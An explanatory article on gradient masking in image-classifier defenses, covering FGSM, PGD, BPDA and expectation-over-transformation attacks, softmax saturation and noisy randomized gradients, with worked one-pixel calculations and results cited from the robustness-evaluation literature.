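# How gradient masking makes machine learning defenses look more robust than they are

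## Adversarial examples, gradient attacks and the meaning of gradient masking

Gradient masking makes some machine learning models look harder to fool than they are. Most methods for fooling a model follow its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. If that direction does not help find inputs that fool the model, these methods fail, even though such inputs still exist close to the original. A researcher who tests a defense only with these methods will overestimate its robustness.

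Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to make a model get them wrong. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reproduces the standard illustration, in which an attacker adds a faint, calculated pattern to a photograph of a panda and an image classifier labels the result a gibbon with high confidence.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual definition. A changed input $x'$ is an adversarial example for the original $x$ if the model misclassifies $x'$ and $\mathcal{D}(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is some measure of distance and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. For images, the common choice of $\mathcal{D}$ is the $\ell_\infty$ distance, the biggest change to any single pixel value. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker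 move every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The limit rests on the assumption that changes this small never alter the right answer. Carlini and colleagues concede that it is a poor match for many real attackers. A malware author, for example, only needs the program to keep working, however different it looks. The limit is still useful because it makes a claim of robustness within a stated $\epsilon$ precise enough for an experiment to refute.

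### Following the gradient

A classifier's loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is low when the model with weights $\theta$ confidently gives input $x$ its true label $y$. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) credits two groups, led by Szegedy and by Biggio, with independently discovering in 2013 that gradient optimization is an effective way to find such changes to the input.

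The cheapest version, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss: $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, and it became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, built their work around it. Its update is

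$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\Pi$ pulls any pixel that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 8/255 and $\alpha$ is 2/255. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit after four steps, and the projection then holds it there.

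The attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one unless the computer rounds it to zero, in which case the pixel stops changing. The gradient must also exist and come out roughly the same each time the attacker computes it. The loss must keep rising for at least the length of a step, even though the gradient describes only an infinitesimal neighborhood of the current point. Gradient masking occurs when one of these conditions fails.

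Researchers had good reason to trust PGD on ordinary networks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on the loss gradient alone would find points with much higher loss. But they tested only normally trained and PGD-trained networks, so their evidence does not show that PGD is reliable against defenses built in other ways. The conjecture also does not cover attacks that work without gradients.

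PGD is a white-box attack: the attacker knows the model, its weights and any defense around it. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. One black-box method is the transfer attack, which computes adversarial examples on one model and tries them on another. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, trained a substitute model on the labels that a target returned, then attacked the substitute. After 800 queries to a handwritten-digit classifier hosted by Amazon, 96.19% of the examples they computed this way fooled it, and 88.94% fooled one hosted by Google. (The budget was large, 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1.)

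Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluations should assume white-box access, on the security principle that an attacker will eventually learn how a system works. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed against a particular defense after its details are final. A white-box attacker can always ignore the gradient and run a black-box attack, so white-box attacks should do at least as well as black-box ones, and if they do worse, something is wrong with the gradient.

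### Why robust accuracy is an upper bound

Worst-case robustness concerns every permitted change, including those no known attack would try. Mądry and colleagues write the quantity as

$$\rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

that is, take each input, find the permitted change $\delta$ that hurts most, and average the resulting losses over the data. Nobody can compute the maximum by trying everything. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and with a budget of 8/255 each can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which gives up to $17^{3072}$ candidates. Random sampling is not much help either. By the arithmetic of Carlini and colleagues, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing a fault that occurs once in a billion.

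Researchers estimate robustness by running an attack and reporting robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model still gets right. An attack checks only a few points for each input. If one of them fools the model, the input is vulnerable, but if none does, the input may be safe or the attack may have missed a point that would fool the model. Robust accuracy under any one attack is therefore at least as high as the worst-case accuracy. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, make the same point in terms of loss: the average loss that an attack $f$ achieves, $\hat{L}(\theta, f)$, is at most the true worst-case loss $L(\theta)$. They call the difference $L(\theta) - \hat{L}(\theta, f)$ the model's obscurity to $f$. Ordinary test accuracy can be too high or too low, and a larger test set reduces the error.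 The error from a weak attack always makes the model look more robust than it is, and adding test images doesn't remove it.

Running several different attacks tightens the bound on a model's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a minimal test for any new defense. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The third, FAB, uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools the model, and the fourth, Square Attack, is a random search that uses no gradient. The defense fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

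Different attacks can give very different estimates of a model's robustness. Croce and Hein tested one model on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and its accuracy on unaltered images was 79.28%. Its accuracy was still 79.28% under FAB, but fell to 39.99% and 32.34% under the two PGD versions and to 20.44% under random search. The four attacks combined reduced it to 18.50%, whereas the model's original paper had reported 52.4%. The worst-case accuracy is therefore somewhere between zero and 18.50%. Random search was more effective than the gradient-based attacks on this model, which suggests gradient masking, because on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues the better PGD version reduced accuracy to 44.28% and random search only to 53.10%.

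### What the term covers

Papernot and colleagues introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Their example was a nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives an input the label of the most similar training example. A tiny change to the input almost never changes which example is nearest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere.

In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) illustrate the weakness with a thought experiment. A classifier reports that a picture is 99.9% likely to be an airplane and 0.1% likely to be a cat. An attacker changes the picture slightly, sees the cat probability rise, and keeps changing it in the same direction. The operator then makes the classifier output only the most likely label, "airplane". Small changes no longer affect the output, so the attacker can't tell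 which direction to follow. But the model still classifies as a cat every picture it did before. The attacker can train a second model that reports probabilities and attack that one, and the resulting pictures will very often fool the first model.

Papernot and colleagues saw this with adversarial training, which mixes adversarial examples into the training data. They trained a digit classifier on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15 and attacked it with a budget of 0.3. Examples computed on the model itself succeeded 10.12% of the time, while examples from an undefended substitute succeeded 38.54% of the time. When they raised the training budget to 0.3, the two rates fell to 0.91% and 1.31%, and they concluded that training against larger changes blocks the transfer attack. It did block the one they tried, but a failed transfer attack also gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy,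 so these results do not establish whether the second model was robust in the worst case.

Later definitions are broader. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small, too noisy or pointed in the wrong direction, whether or not the defender intended this or even knew about it. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a defense as masking its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. This definition has the advantage of stating that adversarial examples exist, which distinguishes masking from real robustness, since gradient attacks also fail on a robust model.

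A crude check for gradient masking is to replace the gradient with random noise and see whether the attack works about as well. *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defenses that compress an image before classifying it, reports that this gave comparable results against one such defense, so the gradient apparently contained almost no information useful to the attack.

### Masking by design

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the narrower term "obfuscated gradients" for masking that a defense's design necessarily causes. They found it in seven of the nine defenses they examined and sorted it into three types.

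Shattered gradients are missing, zero or wrong because the defense contains a non-differentiable step, such as rounding the pixel values, or has a numerical fault. Athalye and colleagues get around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in which the attacker runs the real defense forward but replaces the faulty or non-differentiable part with a similar smooth function when computing the gradient. If that part returns roughly the image it received, the replacement can be the identity function.

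A stochastic gradient changes between evaluations because the defense makes a random choice each time it runs, such as how much to resize the image. The white-box attacker knows the distribution of these choices but not the next draw. Expectation over transformation (EOT) therefore averages the gradient over many draws at every step of the attack. The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so with enough draws the result approaches the gradient of the defense's average output.

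Vanishing and exploding gradients are too small or too large to use. Athalye and colleagues trace them to defenses that run a network repeatedly, feeding each output back in as the next input, which amounts to one extremely deep network. Croce and Hein point out that the gradient of the usual loss is also nearly zero when a classifier puts almost all its probability on one class, and finite-precision arithmetic can round it to exactly zero.

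The categories are useful but not strict. Athalye and colleagues classified a defense called PixelDefend under vanishing gradients, but they broke it with BPDA, their method for attacking defenses with shattered gradients.

### Masking by training and by accident

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) showed that a network can learn to mask its gradients, without anyone designing it to, when it is trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM. Training lowers the network's loss on the examples that the attack produces, which can happen in two ways. The network can become robust, so that no nearby point has a high loss, or its loss surface can curve so sharply around each image that a single gradient step misses points within the perturbation budget where the loss is much higher. The masked network in the paper had a larger average gradient than a standard one (0.17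 against 0.10), so masked gradients aren't necessarily small.

Gradient masking can also occur in models with no defense. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained to read voting marks that returned zero gradients under attack, because floating-point arithmetic in common software and hardware often made them give one answer a probability of exactly 1. The paper defines masking as an attack's incorrect estimate of the gradient. This definition fits the paper's own case but not the one-step training above, where an attacker can compute the gradient correctly and still be misled.

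An evaluator can see a rounding step or a random resize in the code, and an attacker can plan around it. Learned masking can't be traced to any part of the design, as *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) observes, so a defense may depend on it even if its designers tried to avoid it.

### A moved boundary and a turned arrow

Gomes illustrates the difference between robustness and gradient masking with a dot, an arrow and a line. The dot is an image, the line is the decision boundary where the model's answer changes, and the arrow is the gradient at the dot. In an undefended model, the line is close to the dot and the arrow points at it. In a robust model, the line is farther away, beyond the attacker's perturbation budget. In a masked model, the line is still close, but the arrow no longer points at it. An attacker who follows the arrow fails against both the robust model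 and the masked one, and can't tell from that failure alone which of the two it is.

The table shows Gomes's measurements on CIFAR-10, given as the percentage of test images that each model classified correctly. Every attack had a budget of 8/255.

| Training method | No attack | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 27.5 |
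| Adversarial, with FGSM (an unstable run) | 78.0 | 73.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary, with clipped weight updates | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 0.0 |

The figures are all multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of only a few hundred images, but the gaps are far too wide for that to matter. On the FGSM column alone, the third model is easily the best. Gomes also plotted the loss along the arrow. In the undefended network it rose quickly and stayed high, and in robust networks it rose much less. In masked networks it rose sharply very close to the image and then fell, so a full-length step overshot the peak. PGD's shorter steps exposed the FGSM-trained model but did not fully expose the last one, which still classified 11.5% of the images correctly under PGD and none under AutoAttack.

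## Worked calculations: rounding steps and saturated outputs

A calculation done by hand can show how gradient masking arises. A model with one input and two classes is simple enough to locate the decision boundary exactly, which makes it clear whether an attack failed because no adversarial example existed or because the gradient was useless. Such a calculation proves that masking is possible and identifies the step that causes it. Finding out how often masking happens in practice requires measurements on real networks, because the writer of a worked example picks the numbers.

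### A rounding step

Take a classifier that receives one pixel value $x$ between 0 and 1, rounds it down to one decimal place, and computes a score:

$$g(x) = \frac{\lfloor 10x \rfloor}{10}, \qquad s(x) = 20\,(g(x) - 0.55)$$

The model outputs "dark" if the score is negative and "light" if it is positive. At $x = 0.58$ the rounded value is 0.5 and the score is −1, so the model outputs "dark", which we assume is correct. At $x = 0.60$ the rounded value is 0.6 and the score is +1, so the model outputs "light". An adversarial example therefore exists, because the attacker has to change the pixel by only 0.02 and a budget of 8/255 allows about 0.031.

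PGD won't find it because the score is constant between 0.50 and 0.60, so the derivative is zero and the pixel never moves. The derivative is also zero at $x = 0.52$, but the model really is robust within the budget there, because the class flips only after a move of 0.08. About 31% of the inputs between 0.50 and 0.60 are vulnerable, and they have the same zero gradient as the rest.

An attacker can also estimate the slope by finite differences, evaluating the score at two points a distance $h$ apart and dividing the change by $h$. With $h = 0.001$, both scores are −1 and the estimate is zero. With $h = 0.03$, the second point is 0.61, the score changes by 2, and the estimate is about 67. That is much larger than the slope of 20 without rounding, but it has the right sign, and PGD uses only the sign.

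BPDA finds the adversarial input more directly. Using the identity function in place of rounding to compute the slope gives 20. Steps of 2/255 then move the pixel from 0.58 to 0.588, 0.596 and 0.604, and the answer flips on the third step. The substitution works because rounding preserves the overall trend of the input, even though it destroys the local slope. Real defenses with non-differentiable steps include JPEG compression and thermometer encoding, which turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones.

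*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* used a finer staircase, with 255 steps between 0 and 1, to criticize a robustness score called CLEVER. CLEVER samples gradients at random points around an input and uses them, without running an attack, to estimate how far away the nearest adversarial example could be. Goodfellow put the staircase in front of an ordinary, undefended network. The staircase only reduces the input to 8-bit precision, but it makes every sampled gradient zero, so CLEVER would rate the network as highly robust.

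Goodfellow answered the objection that CLEVER is only meant for functions without jumps by replacing each jump with a steep ramp. In the example above, ramps 0.001 wide would make the score continuous, with a slope of 2,000 on the ramps and zero everywhere else. A random point would land on a ramp 1% of the time. So masking doesn't need a non-differentiable step, because the attacker can compute the derivative correctly at almost every input and still learn nothing from it.

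Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, replied that an evaluator who knows about the rounding can combine CLEVER with BPDA. They tried this on a 121-layer image network, rounding each color channel from 8 bits to 3. The average score for the runner-up class fell from 0.142 to 0.102, so the rounding no longer made the network look more robust. They conceded that finite differences would fail on a staircase. This is true when the finite-difference step is much shorter than the distance to the next jump, but not for $h = 0.03$ above. Their fix doesn't address Goodfellow's other objection, that computer arithmetic can flatten a function even when nobody has put a staircase in it, and that CLEVER gives no warning when this happens.

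### A saturated output

Most classifiers compute a raw score $z_i$, or logit, for each class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. The usual attack loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Croce and Hein give its gradient as

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

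The first term lowers the true class's score and the others raise its rivals' scores. If there is only one rival, $p_i = 1 - p_y$ and the terms combine:

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}\,\nabla_x (z_i - z_y), \qquad m = z_y - z_i$$

Here $m$ is the margin, the true class's lead over its rival. The gradient on the right gives the direction that shrinks the lead fastest, and the fraction sets only the length.

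At a margin of 2, the fraction is about 0.12. Multiplying both scores by 100 doesn't change which one is larger for any input, so the decision boundary, accuracy and worst-case robustness stay the same. But the margin rises to 200, and the fraction falls to about $10^{-87}$. The gradient of the scores also becomes 100 times larger, but that offsets only two of the roughly 86 orders of magnitude lost. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about $1.4 \times 10^{-45}$, so the computer stores the gradient as zero and PGD doesn't move the input.

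According to Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, the whole gradient becomes zero at a margin of about 103 in 32-bit arithmetic and 744 in 64-bit. Some hardware and software treat anything below about $10^{-38}$ as zero, which lowers the 32-bit limit to about 87. That may be why one of the networks in *Busting the Paper Ballot* returned a zero gradient at a margin of about 98.

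Part of the gradient disappears much earlier. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so adding anything up to $2^{-24}$, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, to 1 leaves exactly 1. The computer calculates $p_y$ as $1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Once $m$ passes $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$, the denominator rounds to 1, so $p_y$ is exactly 1 and the term $(p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y$ is zero. The rival's probability is still above zero at this point because 32-bit numbers are spaced much more closely near 0 than near 1.

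| Margin | Rival's probability | $p_y$ in 32-bit arithmetic | What is left of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | Both terms |
| 17 | $4.1 \times 10^{-8}$ | 1 | The rival's term |
| 200 | $1.4 \times 10^{-87}$ | 1 | Nothing |

Losing one term of the gradient can reverse the attack's direction. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the true class's score at a rate of 3 and the rival's at a rate of 1. Brightening widens the true class's lead, so the attacker should darken the pixel. At a margin of 17, the correct gradient is $4.1 \times 10^{-8} \times (1 - 3)$, which is negative. The computed gradient is missing the true class's term, which leaves $4.1 \times 10^{-8} \times 1$. This is positive, so PGD brightens the pixel by a full step.

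*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) named this loss of the true class's term "Softmax Collapse". Software libraries do guard against overflow, by subtracting the largest score before taking exponentials, but according to *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) the version in PyTorch, a widely used library, doesn't prevent the collapse. Converting the scores to 64-bit numbers just for the loss computation was enough to remove the instability it caused. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), a small transformer trained with ordinary cross-entropy repeatedly hit loss spikes at a margin of about 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, and stalled at about 5.5 in bf16, a 16-bit format with 8 significant digits ($8 \ln 2 \approx 5.5$). All three papers are about training, but an attack computes the same two terms. (Yu and Xu also report a threshold of 16.64, for a different event. It is where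 the whole gradient vanishes in half precision, whose smallest positive number happens to be $2^{-24}$.)

Real networks do saturate this far. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) found that defensive distillation, an early defense, made a network's scores roughly 100 times larger. Hidden layers can saturate too. A sigmoid unit, which squeezes its input into the range from 0 to 1, has a slope of about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ at an input of 20, and backpropagation multiplies the gradient by one such slope at every layer.

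Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, rebuilt a defense that pushed hidden units to their extremes. Their sigmoid network kept 96.6% accuracy under FGSM. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was exactly zero, so FGSM returned the original image. They then computed the gradient with less steep sigmoids and used it to attack the unmodified network, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. They didn't have the original code, so they couldn't be certain that the published defense failed for the same reason, but another explanation is unlikely for their own version.

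The form of the loss can also degrade the gradient. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defense that required attackers to take an extra logarithm if they wanted to use cross-entropy. The researchers who re-attacked it suspected that this step made the computation unstable and degraded the gradient.

### Attacking the scores

An attacker can avoid this problem by leaving the exponentials out of the loss. The simplest such loss is $-z_y$. Its gradient is $-\nabla_x z_y$ regardless of the margin, so softmax saturation can't make it vanish. But this loss leaves out the other classes' scores. If brightening a pixel raises the true class's score at a rate of 1 and a rival's at a rate of 3, an attacker using this loss will darken the pixel when they should brighten it.

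The CW loss, after Carlini and Wagner, uses the difference:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = \max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CW} = \nabla_x (z_i - z_y)$$

where $i$ in the gradient is the leading rival. This is the two-class cross-entropy gradient without the fraction that shrank to $10^{-87}$. Multiplying the scores by 100 makes it 100 times longer and leaves every sign the same, so PGD takes exactly the same steps as before. The loss is also positive precisely when the model is wrong. It won't help if the scores' own gradients have vanished, as in a network with saturated hidden layers.

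Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the CW gradient. Their alternative, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), divides the true class's lead over its best rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, then negates the result. Scores of 3, 1 and −1 give $-2/4$, and multiplying them by 100 gives $-200/400$, the same value. Across the 43 models they compared, average robust accuracy under the best ordinary version of PGD was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with CW and 50.47% with DLR.

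The gap averages four points but varies a lot. In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 100 steps of PGD with each loss. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for four defenses. "Rescaled" is their proposed loss, which divides all the scores by the current margin before computing cross-entropy. The last column gives published AutoAttack results.

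| Defense | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Rescaled | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12 | 40.07 | 45.10 | 40.15 | 39.77 |
| TRADES | 55.21 | 53.94 | 54.11 | 53.27 | 53.08 |
| MMA training | 47.69 | 48.66 | 48.69 | 47.24 | 39.76 |
| YOPO | 46.05 | 47.02 | 47.55 | 45.08 | 44.83 |

The first row shows saturation in a real defense. Yu and Xu found margins in the thousands on that model, most of them past the 32-bit limit. Croce and Hein had already attacked it with cross-entropy after dividing its scores by 10, 100 and 1,000. Without the division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had almost no effect, while rescaling alone gave a much more accurate result. This is consistent with the arithmetic, since a margin of 10,000 is still too large for a usable gradient after division by 10, but division by 1,000 reduces it to 10.

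In the last two rows, by contrast, cross-entropy was a slightly stronger attack than CW or DLR. Yu and Xu attribute this to CW and DLR using only two or three of the ten scores. On MMA training, every gradient loss left accuracy at 47% or higher, while AutoAttack reduced it to below 40%, so replacing cross-entropy didn't fix the problem there, whatever it was.

Yu and Xu also blame rounding errors in models like TRADES, whose margins never exceeded 10 in their measurements. This is harder to believe, because more precise arithmetic should then have removed most of the problem. When they repeated the attack on TRADES in 16-, 32- and 64-bit arithmetic, the measured robustness hardly changed. Rescaling the scores could strengthen the attack even with perfect arithmetic, because it changes how cross-entropy weights the rival classes. If two rivals trail the true class by 4 and by 6, cross-entropy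 weights them about 7.4 to 1. Dividing the scores by 4 reduces the gaps to 1 and 1.5 and the weights to about 1.6 to 1, so the attack targets both more evenly.

The 2025 paper replaced the fixed rescaling with one recomputed at every step to minimize the relative error. The change gained almost nothing on neural level sets, 40.12% against 40.15%. A two-class calculation suggests why. If $t$ is the margin after rescaling, the length of the gradient is proportional to $t/(1 + e^t)$, which peaks at 0.278 when $t$ is about 1.28 and is already 0.269 at the fixed value of 1.

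### A slope that points the wrong way

In the examples so far, a flat function or a numerical fault misled the attacker. A smooth function with an exact, sizable gradient can do it too. Take another one-pixel classifier, again "dark" below zero and "light" above:

$$s(x) = 20\,(x - 0.60) - 0.1 \sin\big(1000\,(x - 0.58)\big)$$

The first part is a steady climb, and the second is a ripple too small to see on a graph of the whole range. At $x = 0.58$ the score is −0.4, so the answer is "dark". The answer first flips to "light" near 0.5965, well within the budget. Without the ripple it would flip at 0.60, so the ripple makes the model slightly easier to fool. But the slope at 0.58 is $20 - 100 = -80$, which is four times as steep as the underlying climb and has the opposite sign, so following it to raise the score moves $x$ away from the boundary.

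FGSM takes its one large step in the wrong direction. PGD with steps of 2/255 first moves down to 0.572, where the slope is about +19, so it steps back up to 0.58, where the slope is −80. It alternates between these two points for the rest of the attack. Finite-difference estimates depend on the step size $h$, as they did with rounding. The estimate is −64 with $h = 0.001$ and +23 with $h = 0.03$.

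In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) propose fixing this by averaging the loss over random points around the current one. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 multiplies the ripple's contribution to the slope by $e^{-4.5}$, reducing it from 100 to about 1.1, and the average slope at 0.58 is about +19. The noise has to be wide enough to average out the ripple without blurring the boundary. Eustratiadis and colleagues found that smoothing strengthened attacks on both deterministic and random defenses.

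Tramèr and colleagues found the same kind of misdirection in networks that had learned it from training against one-step attacks. The perturbations from a one-step and a multi-step attack had an average cosine similarity of 0.13 on an ordinary image network, where 1 would mean the same direction, and 0.02 on a network trained against one-step attacks. Taking a single random step before computing the gradient made the attack much stronger, because the sharp curvature lay close to the original image. A random step would help less against the ripple above, which covers the whole range, because the slope at a random point has the right sign only about 56% of the time. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* shows a real loss surface that is closer to the ripple, with spikes and local minima throughout.

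Some defenders add the ripple on purpose. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) slightly alters a classifier's output scores so that the loss an outside attacker computes from them is reversed within short, regular intervals, while the overall trend stays accurate enough for honest users. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) points out that on any smooth stretch of the loss curve, the attacker can work out that the direction is reversed and go the other way, so the newer defense puts breaks in the curve. The newer defense changes the gap between the top two scores but never the label, so the decision boundary stays where it was. An attacker who uses only labels is unaffected, and one with white-box access can take the scores before the defense alters them.

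## Worked calculations: randomness and long chains of computation

Randomized defenses make the gradient noisy, and defenses that run a network hundreds of times in a row can make the gradient extremely small or large. Some defenses have both problems. Calculations with a single pixel show how each one misleads an attack.

### The sign of a noisy gradient

Take one entry of the gradient. A single draw, meaning its value for one random choice by the defense, is

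$$g = s + \sigma z$$

where $s$ is the signal (the average over every choice the defense could make), $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and $z$ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. Averaging $n$ independent draws leaves the signal alone and divides the noise by $\sqrt{n}$. PGD uses only the sign, which comes out right with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,|s|/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(a)$ is the chance that a standard normal number falls below $a$.

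Suppose the signal is one tenth of the noise. One draw has the right sign 54% of the time, an average of 100 draws 84%, and an average of 400 draws 98%. These figures don't depend much on the noise following a bell curve. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025), a paper on training networks from gradient signs, gives a lower bound of 52.9% on the single-draw figure for symmetric noise with a single peak.

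The number of draws needed grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. If the signal were a hundredth of the noise, reaching 84% would take 10,000 draws. The formula doesn't depend on how many random settings the defense can choose from, which supports Carlini and colleagues' warning that an exponentially large space of random choices may not make a defense exponentially harder to attack.

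Even 54% accuracy is useful. In an image with 3,072 values, a single-draw step moves about 245 more values in the right direction than in the wrong one. If every value matters equally, the step achieves about 8% of the gain from a perfect step.

### Many small steps in place of averaging

Each step of an attack uses a new random draw. The resulting errors partly cancel over many small steps, but the budget leaves too little room for this when the steps are large. A pixel with a budget of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 has only nine possible positions, four on each side of its starting value, so a few unlucky draws undo all the attack's progress on that pixel.

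The table shows what happens to such a pixel until the attack levels off, again with a signal one tenth of the noise. The calculation assumes that the signal stays constant and the noise is independent at every step. The last column gives the average rise in the loss as a share of the largest rise the budget allows.

| Step size | Draws averaged per step | Chance that a step goes the right way | Share of the possible rise |
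|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 1 | 54% | 26% |
| 2/255 | 10 | 62% | 65% |
| 2/255 | 100 | 84% | 94% |
| 0.1/255 | 1 | 54% | 93% |

The last two attacks end up almost equally strong. The averaging attack needs about ten steps, or 1,000 gradients in total, and the attack with tiny steps needs one or two thousand steps with one gradient each. An evaluator who runs the attack in the first row and sees the loss settle could easily conclude that the attack has converged and the model is robust.

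Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that more steps can also replace multiple random draws per step in real attacks. Against a defense that rotates each image by a random angle, 50 steps with one draw each fooled the model on 100% of images, as did 10 steps with five draws each. They also reran five published attacks without averaging over draws, after retuning the number of steps and the step sizes. The original attacks all succeeded 100% of the time, and the retuned versions succeeded 96.1% to 100% of the time. They call this effect an "implicit expectation across iterations".

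A standard result on noisy optimization explains why the total number of gradients matters more than how the attacker divides them between steps and draws per step. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner, 2022) cites the result that, for a smooth, convex problem, the error after $T$ steps is of order $1/T + \sigma/\sqrt{T}$. Averaging $n$ draws per step replaces $\sigma$ with $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so the second term becomes $\sigma/\sqrt{nT}$, where $nT$ is the total number of gradients. A network's loss isn't convex, so this is only a guide.

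Many small steps with one draw each can work less well than fewer steps that average several draws, though. When Gao and colleagues attacked a defense that adds strong Gaussian noise, 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded 40.3% of the time, while 1,000 steps with one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time. Some loss is expected, because taking the sign of each draw discards its size. With normal noise, an attacker who counts signs needs about 1.6 times as many draws as one who averages first.

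Lopsided noise is worse. Suppose a pixel's gradient is −1 for 90% of the defense's random choices and +11 for the other 10%. The average is +0.2, but a single draw has the wrong sign nine times out of ten, so taking small steps, each based on the sign of one draw, steadily moves the pixel the wrong way. Averaging 1,000 draws before taking the sign gives the right sign about 96% of the time. Kornilov, Zmushko and colleagues (2025) state in *Sign Operator for Coping with Heavy-Tailed Noise* that a majority vote over signs improves with more draws only if each draw is right more than half the time.

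With momentum, the attacker keeps a running average of past gradients and follows its sign, so old draws keep contributing without extra computation. An average that keeps 99% of its old value each step reduces the noise as much as averaging 199 fresh draws. But the running average includes gradients from earlier positions, so it helps only if the signal changes slowly.

In practice evaluators use few draws. *DRIFT* (2025) tested its own defense with five draws at each of 40 steps. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that going from one draw to five strengthened its attack substantially, while going to ten added little and took much longer to run. The right number depends on the ratio of signal to noise, so a number that works for one defense may not work for another. Taking more draws at one point also won't smooth a loss surface that is rough on average.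 Eustratiadis and colleagues still found rough loss surfaces on randomized defenses after averaging over draws.

### Fitting a few fixed draws

An attacker can also pick ten random settings at the start and use the same ten at every step. The gradient then looks stable because the settings don't change, but more steps don't average out their noise. With the same signal-to-noise ratio, the gradient averaged over the ten settings has the right sign for 62% of the pixels, so the attack pushes the other 38% the wrong way at every step.

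The attacker can't see this from their own measurements. If $\sigma = 1$, $s = 0.1$ and the loss is linear in each pixel, the finished attack raises the loss on the ten chosen settings by 0.265 per pixel for each unit of budget. It raises the loss on a fresh setting by 0.025, less than a tenth as much, because it has mostly fitted random variation in the ten draws, much as a model can memorize a small training set.

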